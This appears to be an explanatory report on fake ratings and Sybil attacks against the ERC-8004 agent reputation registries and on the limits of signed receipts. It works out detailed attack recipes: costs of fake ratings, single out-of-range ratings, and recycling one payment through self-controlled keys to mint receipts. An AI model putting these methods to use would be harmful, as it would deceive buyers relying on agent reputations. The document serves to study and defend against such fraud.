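A controller who can write his own ratings doesn't need to buy a good reputation. On the ERC-8004 registries, each rating costs him a few cents at most. In the first study of the registries to cover more than one blockchain, Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch until 13 May 2026.

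### Ratings for empty entries

By 13 May the three registries held 173,473 agents: 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain, 50,985 on Base and 32,343 on Ethereum. Most offered customers nothing to use. Some had no registration file describing them (53% of agents on Ethereum, 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain). Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. Xiong and colleagues call these services live, but they classified agents by the file alone, so the share with a working service may be lower.

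BNB Smart Chain had the most valid files largely because its agents reused a few standard templates. In one case, 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain, had the same description of a trading agent.

On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file. Some of them may have found customers through another platform, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

### How a rating reaches the ledger

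To rate an agent, a reviewer sends the reputation contract a transaction with the agent's number and a value. The reviewer can add two tags to label what the value measures, such as "uptime", and a link to a file with more detail, which may include proof of payment. The contract stores the value and the tags under the reviewer's address. Only that address can revoke the rating, and a revoked rating stays visible.

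The contract doesn't keep a score for each agent. To get one, software sends the contract a list of reviewers, and the contract returns the average of their ratings. So somebody has to decide which reviewers belong on the list.

The contract's only rule about who may rate an agent is that it rejects ratings from the agent's owner and approved operators. Because it compares only addresses, an owner can make a new key, send the new address a little money for gas, and submit the rating from there. A QuickNode guide (2026) advises developers who get an error message when rating their own agent to connect a different wallet.

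Earlier drafts of the Ethereum standard were stricter. In the first, an agent had to authorise each reviewer when it accepted a task. A later draft kept this requirement, gave each authorisation an expiry date, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Requiring authorisation would have stopped a competitor from posting bad ratings for a service it had never used, but an agent could have avoided criticism by authorising only friendly reviewers. It would not have stopped fake customers, because their controller could sign for all of them, and according to the later draft, Sybil attacks were still possible. The deployed contracts require no authorisation and accept any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸.

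### Four conditions

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before a buyer can trust it:

1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few dishonest reviewers can't move the average as far as they like.
3. Each rating comes from a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Manipulating the average costs more than an attacker can gain from it.

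The registries fail all four. They would fail the first even if everyone were honest, because the standard deliberately lets reviewers record any number they find useful, including response times and dollars earned. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and nearly all of those were revenue figures. Other reviewers use 1 to mean "yes". If one satisfied reviewer enters 1 for "reachable" and another enters 100 for "excellent", the agent's average is 50.5.

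A buyer can filter ratings by tag, but this only partly solves the problem. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers seem to score out of 5 and others out of 100.

If the averages measured quality, an agent's score on one blockchain should help predict its score on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the correlation between their two scores was only 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, and a correlation is hard to detect when one score barely varies.

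### The price of a higher average

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to raise the average to t by adding k ratings at the maximum value, v. The old ratings add up to nm and the new ones to kv, so the new average is (nm + kv)/(n + k). For this to be at least t, k(v − t) must be at least n(t − m). The attacker therefore needs

k = n(t − m)/(v − t)

ratings, rounded up to a whole number.

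If the agent has ten ratings averaging 85 and the attacker wants 90 on a scale that ends at 100, he needs 10 × 5/10 = 5 perfect ratings. The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so the five cost him about 1.4 cents. Other cases work the same way:

| Existing ratings | Target average | Perfect ratings needed | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, averaging 85 | 90 | 5 | $0.01 | $0.28 |
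| 10, averaging 85 | 95 | 20 | $0.05 | $1.10 |
| 10, averaging 85 | 99 | 140 | $0.38 | $7.70 |
| 1,000, averaging 85 | 90 | 500 | $1.35 | $27.50 |

Faking a target rating costs more near the top of the scale, because a perfect rating is then only slightly above the target. A long honest record also raises the cost, but too little to matter. On Base, an attacker can outweigh the ratings of a thousand customers for the price of a chocolate bar.

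He can send all the ratings from one address, since the contract doesn't limit how often a reviewer may rate the same agent. On Base, one reviewer had rated a single agent 1,181 times. If he uses a separate address for each rating, he must also pay to send gas money to each address, which should cost less than the rating itself.

Lowering a competitor's average costs even less. If the attacker adds zeros instead of perfect ratings, the same calculation gives k = n(m − t)/t. Pulling an agent with a thousand ratings from 95 down to 90 takes 56 zeros, which cost 15 cents on Base. Raising an agent with a thousand ratings from 85 to 90 takes 500 perfect ratings. The attacker needs fewer zeros because a zero is 90 points from the target, while a perfect rating is only 10 points from it.

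These sums assume that ratings stay within the scale, but the contract does not enforce it, so an attacker needs only one rating, with a value of (n + 1)t − nm. For the agent with ten ratings averaging 85, a single rating of 140 brings the average to 90. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Some services that display the ratings guard against this. QuickNode's registry explorer, for example, leaves out values below 0 or above 100, so an attacker there would need the five ratings.

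Even an attacker who stays within the rating scale usually needs only one rating, because agents have so few. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of the agents on Ethereum had no reviewer by 9 June. Of the 1,652 that had any, 1,473 had exactly one. An agent whose only rating is 80 reaches an average of 90 with one rating of 100. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median rated agent on each chain needs one top rating to reach 90. The median cost of the attack is therefore the fee for one rating: $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

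### Medians

One of Xiong and colleagues' recommendations is to replace the average with a median or with an average that leaves out the extremes. The median is the middle value when all the ratings are in order. Take an agent with these ten ratings:

80, 82, 83, 84, 85, 85, 86, 87, 88, 90

The average and the median of the ratings are both 85. If an attacker adds a rating of one million, the average rises to about 91,000, but the median stays at 85 because the new value counts only as one more rating above the middle.

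An attacker with enough fake customers can still raise the median. Eight ratings of 100 raise it to 89, and a ninth raises it to 90. By then the attacker has spent 2.4 cents on Base, compared with 1.4 cents if the score were an average. In general, he needs about as many fake ratings as there are honest ratings below his target, and free identities let him create that many.

The median is a bigger improvement against sabotage. If a thousand customers have all rated an agent above 90, the 56 zeros would leave its median above 90, and the attacker would need about a thousand zeros to bring it below that. Those would still cost only $2.70 on Base. A median reduces the effect of each fake rating, and works best where something else limits the number of fakes.

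### Evidence of real dealings

The file attached to a rating can include a payment reference or a task number, but the standard makes both optional and the contract doesn't check either. Xiong and colleagues found neither in 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. Ethereum had two ratings with a payment reference, and Base had 770.

Honest reviewers may not have bothered to attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever paid for anything through x402. They counted any USDC transfer in the form of an x402 payment, whoever received it. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made one, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

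The other reviewers wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Xiong and colleagues correctly treat this as the minimum share of ratings with no x402 payment behind them, since a reviewer who paid one agent may have rated another. A rating without an x402 payment can still come from a real customer, who might have paid from a different wallet, by card or on another blockchain, or used a free service. The figures show that a buyer usually has no way to check whether a reviewer used the service, but not how many reviewers didn't use it.

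Even the few payment references are of limited use. Of the 770 on Base, 669 included a number that identifies one particular x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went to the same place, an escrow contract that serves a whole marketplace of agents. That contract pays each agent at an address that doesn't match the one in its ERC-8004 entry. The reference therefore shows that a customer paid for some job in that marketplace, without showing which registered agent did it. (It also cannot show that the customer and the agent have different controllers.)

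### What an attacker could gain

To test the fourth condition, Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of an attack on Base with the x402 payments that agents had received. Among agents with at least one payment the researchers could match to them, the median amount received was $0.70, which is 259 times the $0.0027 fee, and the average was $16.74.

This comparison shows that the attack is cheap, but not how profitable it would be. It uses the money an agent has already received, whereas the owner would gain only the extra income that a better rating brought in, which nobody has measured. If a fake rating had doubled the median agent's income, the owner would have earned another 70 cents in about a hundred days. That is a good return on a quarter of a cent, but too little to justify a fraud unless he can repeat it across thousands of agents.

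Some agents earned much more than the median, and the figures exclude payments made through escrow or into a wallet shared by several agents. A thief may also care more about one large order than steady small ones. So far, though, most agents on these registries have had little worth stealing.

### Tracing who funded the reviewers

Xiong and colleagues then tried to find out how many reviewers were Sybil identities. A new blockchain address usually can't do anything until somebody sends it money for gas, and the ledger records that first sender. If the man behind the translation directory's hundred fake customers funds them all from his own wallet, a researcher can trace them back to him.

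The method links two reviewers if the same address was the *first funder* of both. It also traces funding through intermediate addresses, so if A funded B and B funded C, then B and C belong to A's group. It combines the records of all three blockchains, because the same address can fund one reviewer on Base and another on Ethereum. It excludes first funders that are contracts. Xiong and colleagues flagged every reviewer who shared a funder in this way, then recalculated each agent's score without the flagged reviewers.

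| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents left with no rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

If the flagged reviewers are fake, removing them would remove most of the reputation on BNB Smart Chain and Base. On Ethereum, the quarter of reviewers who weren't flagged wrote more than half the ratings, so most rated agents there would keep at least one rating.

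### Are the flagged reviewers fake?

Two reviewers with the same first funder may have different controllers. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange such as Coinbase or Binance and withdraw it to a new wallet. Exchanges normally pay withdrawals from a few large wallets, so two strangers who use the same exchange can have the same first funder. These exchange wallets are usually ordinary addresses, not contracts, so excluding contracts does not remove them, and Xiong and colleagues describe no separate step that would.

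A platform that gives new users a little gas money would cause the same problem. However, a company that funds fifty of its own agents from one wallet does control them all, so a buyer would be right to count their ratings as a single opinion, even if they are all honest.

The flagged share rose with the number of reviewers, from 59% of 76 to 74% of 618 and 91% of 3,073, which gives some reason to worry about exchanges. If exchanges caused many of the matches, the share should rise this way, because a reviewer in a larger group is more likely to share an exchange with another reviewer. Three blockchains are too few to prove this, and Base may have more fakes because its fees are the lowest. A useful test would be to apply the same method to 3,073 ordinary wallets on Base that have never rated an agent. If it flagged most of those too, the 91% figure would be very weak evidence of fake reviews.

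The behaviour of some groups is much stronger evidence than their funding. Xiong and colleagues describe one group on each blockchain:

- On Ethereum, nine reviewers with one funder wrote 90 ratings for just three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100.
- On BNB Smart Chain, twenty reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings for 312 agents. Almost three quarters of the ratings were 70.
- On Base, one operator funded eighty wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the eighty then never made another transaction.

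The eighty wallets on Base are hard to explain innocently. The funding test alone would have missed them because their first funder was a contract. Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing who had operated the contract. An attacker can also avoid the test in other ways, such as withdrawing money from several exchanges, so the flagged shares could be too low as well as too high.

The twenty reviewers on BNB Smart Chain wrote 74% of all the ratings on that blockchain, but for only 7% of its rated agents, or about seventy ratings each. If these reviewers turned out to be independent, the flagged share of ratings would fall from 96% to 22%, and the flagged share of reviewers from 59% to 33%. But the share of agents left with no rating could fall only from 78% to 71%, since the group rated just 312 agents. That share is therefore the best figure to quote for BNB Smart Chain, because a few heavily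 rated agents can't distort it much.

A shared controller also doesn't prove an intention to deceive buyers. Among agents that kept some ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if they were meant as praise. But it raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Flagged reviewers on Base also rated agents with no registration file about as thoroughly as agents with a working entry, though nobody gains much from praising an agent that customers can't hire. Common tags there include "trustscore" and "contractrisk". Some of these reviewers might be automated services that give every agent a risk score, or platforms filling an empty registry to make it look busy.

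The case for deliberate inflation is strongest on Ethereum, where someone apparently chose to rate the agents that customers might hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that offered a service, compared with 9% of the rated agents with no file. When an agent offering a service also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings had raised its score by a median of 15.9 points.

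So the share of ratings that are fake remains uncertain, and the 90.6% figure does not establish how many reviewers on Base are frauds. It is much better established that a few controllers can produce most of the ratings on a blockchain, and that the ratings come with almost no evidence that the reviewers were real customers.

### Leaving the filtering to others

The Ethereum standard warns that results are open to Sybil attacks unless the caller selects the reviewers, and it does not present a plain average as trustworthy. Its stated contribution is to make ratings public in a common format, on which other parties are meant to build reputation systems, for example by rating the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues disclosed their findings to the standard's proposers and revised their paper in response to the comments, but the standard still leaves reputation systems to others.

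A good argument for this approach is that nobody has found a scoring rule that suits every market, and a rule built into a permanent contract would be hard to replace once attackers had learned to beat it. If the ratings are public, several services can compete to interpret them. A large company could count only ratings from firms it already knows, so a million fake customers would not affect the scores it sees.

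A buyer who knows no reviewers has to get a list of trustworthy ones from somewhere. Rating the reviewers doesn't solve this problem, since an attacker can have his fake reviewers rate one another. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected layer of reviewer reputation did not yet exist. A few services do their own scoring, such as Helixa, which ignores the plain average and computes a separate score for agents on Base, but this helps only buyers who use Helixa. In its description of the reputation registry, QuickNode (2026) leaves Sybil resistance to the services that index the ratings, which include its own explorer. Zhang and colleagues warn against letting an agent turn a score directly into a decision to pay.

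Xiong and colleagues want the standard to include a basic defence by default. Besides the median, they recommend a fixed scale for each tag, a limit on how much each reviewer can contribute, and a record of which ratings are backed by evidence. They would also group reviewers by first funder, limit each group's influence, and stop anyone in an owner's funding group from rating that owner's agent. They haven't built or tested any of these measures.

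Grouping by funder would have counted the nine reviewers on Ethereum as one. But grouping mistakes that only make a study's statistics less accurate would harm people in a working market. If the system treated an exchange as a funder, all of that exchange's customers would share one vote, and none of them could rate an agent whose owner used the same exchange. To prevent this, somebody would have to maintain a list of exchanges. Attackers would also adapt by obtaining many funders, which costs more than making keys, though probably not much more.

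### Paid reviews on Amazon

Researchers who study fake reviews by humans have sometimes had better evidence of who is cheating. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio watched private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited people to post five-star reviews. They used the sellers' offers, rather than suspicious patterns, to identify about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews, and followed the products' ratings and sales.

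The reviewer usually bought the product on Amazon and posted the review, and the seller then refunded the full price through PayPal. Some sellers added a commission of a few dollars. Each fake review therefore cost the seller at least the product and Amazon's fees. A $5 commission alone would pay for about 1,850 ratings on Base.

Ratings and review counts rose while the sellers were recruiting reviewers. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, which suggests that many buyers had been misled into buying poor products. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of the fake reviews from other causes, and found that the reviews had increased sales substantially.

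Xiong and colleagues did not try to measure this kind of harm. Human shoppers are only a rough guide to what purchasing agents will do. In Karten and colleagues' simulated car market, the buyers made little systematic use of reputation, which would limit the harm from fake ratings. But an agent told to hire the best-rated service would be easier to fool than most people.

Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on the products in the study, but took more than a hundred days on average, by which time the seller had already made the extra sales. On the ERC-8004 registries, no central party can delete a rating. Amazon also had accurate purchase records for these reviews. The reviewers had bought the products, but the sellers had paid them back somewhere that Amazon couldn't see.

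## What does a receipt prove?

Agents can keep far more detailed records than Amazon had of those purchases. Developers have proposed several formats for a *receipt*, a signed or publicly settled record that a particular dealing took place between two identities.

### The parts of a receipt

Suppose a law firm's agent pays the translation agent $200 to translate a contract. A complete receipt for the job would include:

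- the identities of both agents, usually their public keys
- the request, with a hash of the contract
- the amount paid
- the time
- a hash of the finished translation
- the signature of one or more parties
- a link to an earlier receipt, usually that receipt's hash

Changing one comma in the translation changes its hash, so nobody can later swap in a different file unnoticed. A stranger also can't read the contract from its hash. The link protects the order of the receipts, because if someone alters or removes an old one, the hash in the next receipt no longer matches.

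One of the older formats comes from file-sharing networks. *TrustChain* (Otte, de Vos and Pouwelse, 2020) proposed that both parties sign each record, and *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, is a version for agents. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional feature in which a seller's server signs a receipt after each successful payment. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, in which the service an agent calls signs a record for the agent's owner. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), another individual draft, mainly covers records of whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool.

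None of the four requires every part:

| Part | TrustChain (Iftode) | x402 | Sello | Farley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identities | Both keys | Payer's address and seller's signing key | Service's key and a code derived from the agent's access token | Issuer, and sometimes the agent |
| Request | Whatever the parties write | Web address | Type of action and hash of the input | Tool name, optional hash |
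| Amount | Optional | No | Optional | Only in spending receipts |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the result | Optional | No | Yes | Optional |
| Link to an earlier receipt | Yes | No | No | Optional |

An x402 seller signs the price in a separate *offer* that it sends before payment. The client's software then checks that the offer and the receipt have the same web address and network, that the payer is one of the client's wallets, and that the receipt is recent. If the seller makes two offers for the same address at different prices, the receipt will match both.

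### Making and checking a receipt

Under Iftode's draft, each agent keeps its own numbered history, and a receipt consists of two halves:

1. The law firm's agent writes the first half. It contains both public keys, a description of the job, the time, the number 41 if this is the agent's 41st entry, and the hash of entry 40. The agent signs it.
2. The translation agent checks that half and writes its own. It copies the job description exactly, refers to the firm's entry 41, and adds its own next number and the hash of its own previous entry. Then it signs.
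3. The firm's agent checks that the description has not changed and stores both halves.

A stranger can check the receipt by recalculating the hash of each half, verifying both signatures, and confirming that the halves refer to each other and describe the same job. Everyone must write the data in exactly the same form, with sorted fields and no extra spaces, because a single added space would change the hash.

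The stranger also has to get the public keys from somewhere other than the receipt. Otherwise, a forger could change the amount, sign the new version with his own key, and put the matching public key in the receipt, so that the signature would verify. Farley added a rule against taking keys from the receipt after a public test of an earlier draft exposed this weakness. The keys may come from, for example, an authenticated web address, a DID document or the verifier's own settings.

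The second half must copy the first exactly, so a pair started before the work is done can't include a hash of the result. Iftode recommends a set-up in which a program running beside the buyer's agent writes the first half before forwarding the request. The agents would need to make another pair after delivery to show what the translator delivered.

### Who signs?

A signature commits only the party that made it, so the value of a receipt depends on who signed:

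| Signer | Lie it prevents | Lie it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own platform | An outsider alters the record later | The platform invents a job or leaves one out |
| The seller | A stranger claims to have bought something | The seller invents customers |
| The buyer | The seller claims work for someone who never agreed | The buyer praises work that never happened, or gives too little credit |
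| Both | One party invents a dealing with an unwilling partner | The two invent a dealing together |
| An evaluator | The seller claims approval that the evaluator never gave | The evaluator secretly works for one side |
| The payment ledger | Someone claims a payment that never happened | Someone pays for nothing, or pays himself |

Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and concludes that the called service doesn't sign in any of the seven. In most of them the signer is the agent, its platform, or a gateway that the operator controls. He seems to be wrong about Signet, because he also describes a version of it in which the tool server signs its responses with its own key. Farley's reference program sits between the agent and its tools and signs for whoever runs it. Farley suggests also submitting receipts to Rekor, a public log, so that the operator can't backdate them,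 though the operator could still leave out an embarrassing one.

With x402, the seller signs the receipt, which the documentation compares to a "Verified Purchase" label. If a marketplace required such a receipt with each rating, a competitor could no longer post 56 zeros without buying anything. But a seller who wants to praise himself can use his key to sign receipts for a hundred customers who never paid. To protect privacy, the receipt leaves out the ledger's transaction number by default, so readers can't easily look up the payment. A marketplace that wants evidence of payment should require that number.

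In the design in *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse, 2023), a participant who has received help signs a certificate stating the total so far, which the helper can show to others. A helper can't forge a certificate from an honest participant, but Nasrulin and colleagues point out that participants can collude to acknowledge contributions that never happened, even if the network restricts who may join.

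Under the Ethereum escrow standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator decides whether a job is complete. The evaluator can attach a hash of its reasons, which a reputation system could use. In the standard's forum discussion, a participant passed on a description of an attack in which one party controls both the provider's and the evaluator's addresses. That party marks the job complete and collects the money, the client gets nothing, and the record looks normal.

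A payment ledger is good evidence that money moved, but poor evidence of why. *A402* (2026), which proposes tying payment to the execution of a service, notes that x402 facilitators broadcast payments without checking that anyone performed the service. Even identifying an x402 payment can be hard. Ling and colleagues explain that no protocol event marks an x402 payment on the Solana blockchain, so it appears as a token transfer.

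Some authors use the word "receipt" for something else. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a user signs a "delegation receipt" before the agent acts. It proves that the user gave permission, whether or not a dealing follows.

### Sello

Figuera's aim is to let an owner find out what an agent did without relying on the agent or the company that runs it. The procedure is:

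1. The owner gets an access token for the agent that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. When the agent calls a service, the service checks the token and either does the work or refuses.
3. The service writes a receipt, encrypts it with the owner's key, signs it, and submits it to a public log. Independent witnesses co-sign the log's state, so the log's operator can't quietly change an old entry.
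4. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

A hacker who takes over the agent can't forge these receipts, because the services hold the signing keys. If he steals a service's key, he can forge that service's receipts and backdate them to before the theft. Sello therefore uses the date the log accepted a receipt, and owners reject any that arrived after the service revoked its key. Forgeries he submits between the theft and the revocation still pass.

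Receipts take little computing to make and check. On a laptop with a simulated log, Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to make a receipt and 0.28 to check one, and each receipt takes up 467 bytes. The obstacle to adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026, is that services gain nothing by issuing receipts. He suggests that regulators could require them, that payment systems could refuse to pay services that don't issue them, or that customers might pay more for services that do.

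Sello also solves a different problem from the translation buyer's. An agent's owner can read its receipts, but a prospective customer can't, and the agent's operator may own the services that sign them. Figuera assumes that at least one service is honest. If an action involved several services, a missing receipt from one would be suspicious, but he does not offer this as a guarantee.

### Withheld receipts and double histories

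A party with something to hide can present only its good receipts, and the valid signatures on those don't rule out others that it withheld. Figuera describes this problem for public logs, where the operator could return half the matching entries and each would pass inspection. An owner can download the whole log, use several logs, or demand a signed statement that the results are complete. None of these helps if the agent acted without calling any participating service, because then no receipt exists.

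TrustChain's numbering makes omissions easier to notice. If the translation agent shows entries 1 to 90 and 92 to 100, a buyer can see that entry 91 is missing. The agent could still hide its latest failures by showing only entries 1 to 80, because that leaves no gap. Customers keep their own copies, but to detect this omission the buyer would have to find a customer whose record refers to a later entry, such as the translator's entry 95.

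A cheat can also keep two histories. Suppose the translator signs an entry 91 with an unhappy customer, then signs a different entry 91 with a happy one and shows only the second. Anyone who obtains both has proof of fraud, because an honest agent never signs two entries with the same number. Iftode's draft sets the offender's score to zero. Otte and colleagues detect such fraud afterwards instead of preventing it, so the whole network doesn't have to agree on every record. The cheat can profit until someone sees both entries, and can then return under a new key.

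The rule can also catch honest operators. If ten copies of the translation agent share one key and each keeps its own count, they will soon sign conflicting entries. An agent restored from last week's backup could do the same. Operators would need one shared counter, or a separate key for each copy.

No numbering scheme can force a party to sign. If the translator takes the $200 and disappears, the law firm's agent has only its own half of the receipt, which it could also have written to slander an honest seller. Otte and colleagues suggest splitting a large deal into small ones and stopping as soon as the other side refuses to sign, so that the buyer risks only one instalment.

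### The privacy cost

Publishing receipts makes them harder to hide, but it also exposes business relationships. A competitor could read the translation agent's receipts to learn who its customers are, how often they order and what they pay. *A402* lists this among x402's weaknesses and proposes combining many payments into one ledger transaction that shows only total balances. This protects the parties' privacy, but outsiders can no longer see individual sales on the ledger.

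Despite encryption, a Sello entry shows which service signed it and a hash of the agent's token. Anyone with the token can calculate the same hash and find the agent's other entries. Every service the agent has shown the token to can do this, so a translation service could learn which other services its customer uses.

Farley's draft includes an optional way to reveal one field at a time. The issuer combines each field with a random number, hashes the result, combines all the hashes into a single value and signs it. To reveal the amount, the holder discloses that field, its random number and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the signed value. The random numbers stop a reader from hashing the names of likely customers until one matches the hash of a hidden field.

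The translator could use this method to prove that it earned $200 without naming the customer. But a buyer worried about Sybil identities mainly needs to know who the customers were, because a hundred receipts with hidden customers could all come from one person.

### One controller with two keys

A receipt can contain every part listed earlier, with valid signatures from both parties and a real payment on the ledger, even when one person controls both parties.

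The man behind the translation directory's hundred fake customers could produce such receipts by reusing $200. He sends the money from a fake customer's wallet to his service, along with a contract he found online, and the service returns a translation. Both agents sign, the hashes match, and the ledger confirms the payment. He then moves the $200 to the next fake customer and repeats the process until he has a hundred receipts for $20,000 of sales, and he still has the $200. Gas for a hundred x402 payments comes to about 26 cents at the average Ling and colleagues measured on Base, and the facilitator normally pays it.

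A receipt is therefore evidence that somebody recorded a transaction between two keys. It doesn't show that the keys belong to independent parties or that the service was good. A hash of a page of gibberish, for example, is just as valid as a hash of a good translation.

Receipts are much more useful when the buyer knows one of the signers. A buyer that got the law firm's key from a trustworthy source can be fairly confident that a receipt with the firm's signature came from a real customer. If the buyer knows neither signer, it should give a co-signed receipt hardly more credit than an unsigned claim, beyond what the cost of producing the receipt justifies.

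### A good record in the wrong skill

Genuine receipts can mislead even when every customer is independent. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) study a setting where a program checks each task's outcome, so nobody can lie about the results.

An agent may be excellent at one skill and useless at another, so Xia and Wang estimate a separate score for each skill. Agents often have few records in any one skill, and the estimate therefore borrows from related skills. With two skills, the estimate for the one the buyer needs is

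(ns + βmr)/(n + βm).

Here n is the number of recorded tasks in that skill and s is their average score, from 0 to 1. For the related skill, m is the number of tasks and r is the average score. The weight of a related task relative to a direct one is β, so at β = 0.1, ten related tasks count as much as one direct task.

An agent with ten phone tasks averaging 0.6 and twenty note-taking tasks averaging 0.9 gets an estimate of (6 + 1.8)/(10 + 2) = 0.65 for phone tasks. An agent that has completed one note-taking task perfectly and has never tried a phone task gets a perfect estimate for phone tasks, (0 + 0.1)/(0 + 0.1) = 1. This happens because β and m cancel out when n is zero, leaving only r.

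Xia and Wang tested this on published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps. They added an imaginary attacker with a perfect note-taking record and no ability at phone tasks, then assigned each task to the agent with the highest estimated ability. The attacker got the phone tasks, even with only one note-taking task on its record. *Routing regret*, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the chosen one, rose from 0 to 0.94.

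Signatures and proofs of identity would not have helped, because the attacker needed no fake customers and made no false claims. Its perfect record also distorted the test of whether skill-specific scores were useful. Without the attacker, choosing agents by skill improved results on the two skills by 0.19. With the attacker included in the overall ranking, choosing by skill appeared to make results worse by 0.06, which would have led the market's operator to return to a single score per agent.

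This pool had about 24 tasks per agent in each skill, and Xia and Wang acknowledge that borrowing adds little when records are that plentiful. In a simulation with only one task per agent in each skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. Borrowing is therefore most useful in a new market, where most agents have very short records, but that is also where the attack is most worrying.

Limiting how many note-taking tasks count doesn't stop the attacker, because one task is enough. Borrowing only between skills whose scores rise and fall together didn't help either, because note-taking and phone scores had a real correlation of 0.86. A rule against borrowing for any skill the agent has never tried brought regret back to 0. However, under this rule an honest agent gets no credit for related experience when it first moves into a new skill.

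The attacker can get around the rule by trying one phone task and failing. Its estimate is then 0.1m/(1 + 0.1m), where m is the number of note-taking tasks, and in the test it needed 64 of them to outweigh the failure. After two or more failures, it didn't succeed even with 64, the most that Xia and Wang tried. The formula implies that 128 would outweigh two failures, because doubling both the failures and the note-taking tasks leaves the estimate unchanged.

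Xia and Wang describe this cost as steep, but they measure it in tasks rather than money. At one cent per note-taking task, 64 tasks would cost 64 cents. If the attacker happened to succeed at its one phone task, all its records would be perfect and it would need no others. Requiring several direct successes would be safer than requiring one attempt, but would also keep honest newcomers out for longer.

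Xia and Wang exclude work such as translation and summarisation, whose results no program can judge. Buyers of such work would have to rely on ratings, which brings back the problem of fake customers.

### Small sales before a large fraud

The same mistake can occur with amounts. Suppose the translation service sells single-sentence translations for a cent each and delivers all of them. After 500 sales it has 500 genuine receipts from real customers and has earned $5. It then accepts a $500 order, takes the payment and disappears. The earlier receipts showed only that the service was honest when cheating would have gained it a cent.

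A buyer could protect itself by looking for past jobs of similar value, much as Xia and Wang's rule checks for direct experience. The buyer can't do this with an x402 receipt alone, because the receipt omits the amount. Iftode's scoring method gives every record the same weight regardless of value, so 500 one-cent jobs count for more than 100 jobs worth $200 each.

Looking for jobs of similar value makes the fraud more expensive, because the seller must first complete some large jobs honestly or stage them with his own money. It also makes it harder for a small honest seller to get a first large order. Splitting that order into instalments would help. If the buyer sends the four hundred pages in forty batches of ten, a seller who disappears gets paid for one batch at most. But the order then produces forty receipts instead of one, which makes the number of receipts an even worse guide to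 the seller's experience.

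## How can receipts be weighted so that fake identities gain little?

A buyer needs a rule for turning receipts into a score, and that rule determines how much an attacker has to spend. Suppose an honest translation service has 1,000 customers who have each paid it $1. The attacker wants his own service to score as high by using fake customers, and he pays $0.017 in fees to fund each fake customer's wallet and make one payment from it.

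### Payers, payments and charges

The simplest rule counts distinct payers. The attacker makes 1,000 keys and has each one pay his service once, which costs him $17. The payments can be tiny, and he gets them back anyway.

A rule that adds up payments is a hundred times cheaper to beat than one that counts payers, because the attacker can reuse the same money, as he did with the $200 earlier. By paying himself the same $100 ten times, he can show $1,000 in sales for 17 cents in fees.

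The marketplace could instead take a non-refundable charge of 1% on every payment and count only the charges. An attacker would then pay $10 on top of the fees for every $1,000 of fake purchases. Honest purchases incur the same charge, which takes a fifth of a service's profit if it earns 5 cents on the dollar. The money must go somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the marketplace keeps it, the operator can build records for its own agents almost for free.

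| What the score counts | Attacker's cost to match the honest service | Extra cost to honest trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct payers | $17.00 | None |
| Total payments | $0.17 | None |
| Charges of 1% | $10.17 | $10 |
| Whichever of these measures is lowest | $27.00 | $10 |

Prost proposes scoring each service by the lowest of several measures. To match the honest service on every measure, the attacker needs 1,000 payers who each pay a full dollar, so he pays both the $17 in fees and the $10 in charges. In Prost's simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake identities lost rank under this approach, but the ranking of honest accounts also matched their quality less closely. For example, an honest service with three large customers would score badly because it has few payers.

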